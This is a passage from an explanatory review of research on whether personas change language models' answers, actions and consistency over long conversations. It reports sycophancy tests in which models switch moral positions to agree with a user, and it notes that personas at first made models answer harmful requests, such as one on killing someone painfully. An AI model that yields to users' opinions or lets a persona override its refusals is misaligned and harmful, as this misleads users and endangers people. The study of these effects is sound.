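Kinzinger and Hartmann tested the same Gemma 4 model with and without reasoning, which they turned on with an instruction in the prompt. For Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, they used separate reasoning and chat versions, so differences in training could have contributed to those results.

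### Getting things wrong in character

The most direct test on current models goes against both halves of the original claim. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis et al., 2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long? Many people say 27, but a hole has no dirt in it. Someone who tends to go with a first impression should fall for such puzzles more often, and so should a model that plays this person well.

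The researchers created 150 personas with different ages, jobs and personalities, 30 at each of five levels of reflection. Each persona answered eight puzzles. The table shows how often the models gave the tempting wrong answer with reasoning turned off and with it turned on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.1% | 12.7% |
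| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro made these mistakes many times more often with reasoning on. Reasoning normally makes a model better at puzzles, so the models most likely used it to work out what the persona would say. They followed the persona more closely, and their accuracy depended on it more. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly for almost every persona, as the original claim predicts, but it also did so with reasoning off.

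Models can make such mistakes without a reasoning stage. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the tempting answer 21.3% of the time at its minimal thinking level. Claude Fable 5 gave it 36.2% of the time at its default settings, close to the rates in people. People gave it 33% of the time on one of the two sets of puzzles, after adjusting for those who had seen them before, and 41% of the time on the other.

The imitation is still crude. In a larger run with 471 personas, half of those played by Claude Sonnet 5 got every puzzle right on each set, and most of the others got nearly everything wrong. Only 20% got two or three out of four on the better-known set, compared with 73% of people. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.88 or higher in every model that made mistakes, but at only 0.36 in people. The models seem to play each persona as either the type to be fooled or not, across every puzzle.

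These results may be compatible with the steadier accuracy that Oh and colleagues found in Qwen3. A persona described as having a low level of reflection gives a model a reason to answer wrongly, whereas a carpenter persona gives it no clear reason to get a mathematics problem wrong. Models may also differ in whether they treat a persona as a way of helping or as a person to imitate, and the prompt can determine which they do. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved every puzzle with every persona until Weatherhead and colleagues told it that plausible wrong answers were part of playing the role correctly. It then gave the tempting wrong answer 10.2% of the time.

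## Whether personas change actions and last through a conversation

Playing a football fan can change a model's answers to a moral questionnaire, but the questionnaire covers only the fan's opinions. A company that tests its online shop on simulated customers needs each one to buy what the real customer would buy. A model playing a tutor or companion also has to stay in character for dozens of messages.

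### Broad traits in two behavioural tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared how personas changed models' descriptions of themselves with how they changed the models' behaviour. They tested six small chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and six large ones, including Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The researchers built two personas from lists of trait words, using three prompting strategies from earlier research. One persona was agreeable, which should make a model more sycophantic, or quicker to give in to a user's opinion. To test this, they had the models answer moral dilemmas, then showed them each dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether they switched sides. The other persona was good at self-regulation, which should make a model take fewer risks. They measured risk-taking with a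 card game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing points for bad ones.

The statistical test uses a model's score to predict whether the model had the persona, so a score that the persona changed a lot is a good predictor. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β, so a β of 3.95 multiplies the odds by about 52. For self-reported agreeableness, β was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the prompting strategy. For self-reported self-regulation, it was between 2.2 and 2.9.

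The personas barely affected the behavioural scores. For sycophancy, β ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and even 0.32 multiplies the odds by only 1.4. For risk-taking, β ranged from −0.14 to 0.20, and none of the results was significant.

Two design choices made a weak result more likely. Han and colleagues picked these tasks because they had given the most counterintuitive results in an earlier part of the study, which didn't use personas. They also estimated a single effect across all 12 models, so a persona that made some models more sycophantic and others less would seem to have no effect. It also isn't obvious that an agreeable person should abandon a moral judgement because someone disagrees. Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour.

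### When self-reports predict behaviour

A year later, the same research group tested 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). The tests covered sycophancy, the card game, honesty about how confident the models were, and implicit bias (linking social groups with good or bad words). The researchers asked the models about general traits, such as caution, and also about what they intended to do in the particular task.

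When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, a model's stated intentions and attitudes predicted its behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. The average correlation was 0.40 on the three tasks other than implicit bias, whereas general traits reached 0.07 at best. On implicit bias, stronger intentions to be fair went with more biased answers. But some of this link depended on the model seeing its earlier answers. When the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty.

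Kocielnik and colleagues then gave the models 30 personas, character descriptions chosen to vary in background, occupation and personality. A model playing a definite character might say and do consistent things even in separate conversations. The personas made self-reports steadier between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. However, they did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked it. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which already had the link, it weakened but persisted.

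The researchers warn that a product with a persona may describe itself distinctively without acting distinctively, but their correlations don't quite show this. Suppose a gambler persona turns over 20 cards and an accountant persona turns over 5, but both say they intend to play carefully. The self-reports wouldn't predict the behaviour, even though the persona changed it a great deal. The study is good evidence against using a questionnaire to predict what a persona will do, but weaker evidence that personas don't change behaviour.

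### Specific preferences

In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on traits that point to a particular choice, such as being vegan. The benchmark has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Each trait is one of hundreds of details in a full persona profile, and the task never mentions it.

In the survey version of the vegan task, the model answers three food questions, each with two plant-based dishes and two meat dishes as options, so random guessing would succeed one time in eight. In the chat version, it discusses dinner with a scripted assistant that keeps suggesting animal products. It also orders a meal on a mock restaurant website and in a desktop app. About four-fifths of the benchmark's checks are automated with programs, such as checking the final order, and a language model judges the open-ended chats.

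The best models usually acted on the trait. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%, while the weakest model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, passed 50.5%. Even the strongest models had some odd failures. When setting up a new device for someone sceptical of social media, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every step correctly but chose photo-sharing and public feed apps.

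The table shows the median model's pass rate, in percent, for several kinds of trait.

| Kind of trait | Survey | Chat | Website | Desktop app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 81.2 | 49.3 | 68.1 | 73.0 |
| Media | 85.1 | 49.0 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| Sports | 66.7 | 34.4 | 52.9 | 48.4 |
| Values and motivation | 86.2 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 73.5 |
| Worldview | 82.4 | 59.3 | 83.7 | 73.4 |
| Attitude to risk | 75.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 82.4 |
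| Health | 100.0 | 71.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Scores for food preferences dropped by 32 points between the survey and the chat. Part of that drop reflects how well a model resists persuasion, since the chat partner argues against the persona's choice. The website and the app have no such partner, and their food scores fall between those of the survey and the chat. Values and attitudes to risk were much more stable in chat. Health did somewhat better than food, but its figures come from only about 30 tasks.

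The surveys and chats in this table also contain different tasks. For a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues took 140 scenarios, each testing a single trait, that six OpenAI models had completed in all four settings. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the six, passed 85.0% of these in the survey and 85.7% in chat, so the gap disappeared for that model. The gap between survey and chat was 5.7 points for GPT-6 Sol and 15.7 points for the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. All six did worse in the desktop app than in the survey, by 5 to 24 points, though some of those failures may be misplaced clicks rather than failures to act in character.

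Astra passed 64.3% of the scenarios in all four settings. This is less inconsistent than it sounds. If its failures in the four settings were independent, it would pass only

0.850 × 0.857 × 0.893 × 0.800 ≈ 0.52

of them everywhere.

The scores lack a no-persona baseline. Without a persona, few models would order three vegan dishes, but many might still be careful with money. High scores for values and risk could therefore reflect the model's default behavior as much as the persona.

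### What the same model would have done anyway

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared characters' actions with what the model would do without the persona. They turned 40 stories and drama scripts into simulated worlds, stopped each plot partway through, and had six models play the characters from there. Whenever a character faced a choice with consequences, the researchers had the model choose again with the personality removed from the prompt but the character's name, location and factual memories left in.

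A judge model rated each action on a five-step scale: yielding, holding, pressing on, openly opposing, and crossing a line, such as by force or deception. It also decided which steps fit the persona, without seeing what the character had done. In the table, an action is disputed if the model's choice without the persona did not fit the persona.

| Model | Action fits persona | Would fit without persona | Persona changed the action, and it fits | Persona's share of disputed actions |
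|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 74% | 17% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 73% | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 81% | 7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 86% | 74% | 18% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 72% | 16% | 54% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 74% | 16% | 60% |

Only about a quarter of all actions were disputed, because the models would usually have acted in a way that suited the persona without being given it. Five of the models followed the persona in 54% to 68% of the disputed actions, and Gemini did so in 36%. A model can therefore score above 80% for adherence while the persona changes fewer than one in five of its actions.

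Zhang and colleagues interviewed every character at five points in the story, and these figures exclude those whose answers did not match their persona closely enough. The share of characters that passed ranged from 66% under Qwen to 83% under GPT. The exclusion makes sense for studying what an intact persona does, but a company that uses personas also gets the characters that fail. If the excluded characters behaved more like the default model, including them would lower the persona's share of disputed actions.

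A character could pass the interview without the persona changing its actions. Isolde Varne's persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this perfectly in every interview. But when the story called for force, Claude had her back down, just as it did without the persona. Among the characters who passed, the persona was no more likely to change the actions of those with higher interview scores.

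By default, the models were often more cautious than the characters. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did so 80% of the time, compared with 66% without the persona. Only seven of the 240 simulated stories ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict.

The persona's total influence may be larger than the table shows, because removing the persona at one decision leaves in place the earlier story, which the persona had already shaped. Or it may be smaller, because each model played each story only once, and some of the changed actions may be ordinary variation between runs.

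### Personas in a strategy game

A persona may also fail to affect an action because the model can't work out what the character would do. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) tested 50 personas with GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small in a world-conquest game similar to Risk.

Before play, each model set priorities for rules such as attacking when it had at least twice as many units as the defender. Software then chose the moves at random, weighted by those priorities. In one version, the model set the priorities directly from the persona. In the other, it answered a questionnaire in character, and a fixed formula turned the answers into priorities.

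When GPT-4o set priorities directly, personas that sounded like strategic thinkers did hardly any better than the rest. The correlation between strategic thinking and skill was 0.08 in one tournament and 0.05 in another, compared with 0.49 and 0.40 with the questionnaire. In one of the questionnaire tournaments, a geopolitical strategist ranked first and a young child laughing at a street performer ranked last.

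The questionnaire may have helped by making the model state the character's preferences, just as writing a note first helped a small vision-language model look at the right part of a web page. But the researchers decided which answers favoured which rules, so their choices created part of the link between personality and play. Players also differed from one another under the direct method, though not in the way their descriptions would suggest. Their rankings were more consistent between tournaments than those from the questionnaire (a correlation of 0.52 against 0.28).

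### A hundred exchanges in character

Most of these tests are short, but *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used conversations of just over 100 exchanges, longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. It tested two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Nemotron (Nvidia's models based on Llama), plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system message assigned the model one of eight fictional characters, such as the boastful hunter Gaston or the computer HAL 9000, and instructed it to stay in character.

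In persona-directed conversations, the user interviewed the character with questions such as what its favourite book was. In goal-oriented ones, the user made ordinary requests taken from real conversations, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it fitted the character's background, matched the character's style, and avoided slips such as mentioning being a language model. One of the researchers also rated 50 sample replies, and the judge's score was within one point of the researcher's on 94% of them.

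All three scores fell as the conversations went on. In goal-oriented conversations, they were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In persona-directed conversations, the loss became significant only in the final rounds. Even the longest conversation filled less than three-quarters of its model's context window, so the scores did not fall because the models ran out of context. Goal-oriented conversations also scored lower than persona-directed ones with the same number of tokens.

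A request for a shortbread recipe gives Gaston less chance to boast than an interview does, which could explain some of the difference. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore also asked fixed sets of questions at ten points in each conversation, the first before any dialogue had taken place. On questions about the character's own life and expertise, answers got worse over both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them. On a personality interview, the models' answers moved away from the character's profile and towards those they gave without a persona, especially in goal-oriented conversations.

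The models therefore drifted back to their default manner instead of becoming incoherent. The number of word patterns that distinguished persona answers from baseline answers fell by 41%. Some of the drift was useful, because personas at first made models more willing to answer harmful requests, and this effect faded. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, initially answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused it after 102 exchanges. The same drift would be a problem for a tutor persona that is supposed to ask questions, because the model would go back to giving answers. Personas also reduce instruction-following in open-ended tasks.

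Larger models lost less of the persona. The researchers sorted the models into three groups: the smaller model in each family, the larger one, and Gemini. The loss on character-specific questions was about 18 percentage points smaller with each step up. Gemini is a single model of unknown size from another series, so its training may explain part of the trend. Within families, the larger model also tended to lose less, but the loss remained significant even in the largest models.

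The characters in the story worlds did not fade in the same way. Their average interview scores stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100 and typically did not decline over a median of 18 rounds. The models playing them were newer, and the runs had fewer rounds. The story also kept prompting them to stay in character, as a persona-directed conversation does.

### Whether the action studies conflict

Studies seem to disagree about actions mostly because they measure different things. A specific preference such as veganism rules out choosing salmon, but a broad trait such as agreeableness doesn't determine whether to change sides on a moral dilemma. If a broad trait leaves an action unchanged, the model may have ignored the trait, or the trait may never have implied a different action. Han and colleagues' test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Their result is a good reason not to expect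 one adjective to control behaviour, but it does not show that personas affect only words. The high pass rates for specific preferences make that conclusion hard to defend.

The high pass rates are also compatible with the small share of changed actions in the story worlds, because adherence counts every suitable action, including those the model would have taken without the persona. Long tasks add a separate difficulty, because a model may understand a preference at the start but later stop acting on it.

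This explanation is based on comparing studies that also used different models. Han and colleagues tested chat models from 2025 and earlier, while AgentPersonaBench tested 2026 models with a moderate amount of reasoning. Newer models may simply be better at acting in character, whatever the trait.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving old and new models the same decision, such as whether to accept a shop's payment plan. The persona would contain a broad trait ("You are cautious"), a specific preference ("You never buy on credit") or the opposite of either, and some runs would have no persona as a baseline. The models would face the decision either as a single question or at the end of a long shopping task, and nobody would argue for any option. A program would record the purchase, and repeated runs would show how much it varies by chance.

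If the kind of trait matters most, the specific preference should change purchases in both versions, while the broad trait should change few in either. If length matters most, both should affect the single question and fade in the long task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, each condition would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

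independent decisions, so the researchers would need many different shops and products.

In half of the long tasks, the prompt should repeat the persona just before the decision. If the reminder restores the effect, the persona had faded during the task. If it makes no difference, the model probably still had the persona available but did not apply it to the choice.
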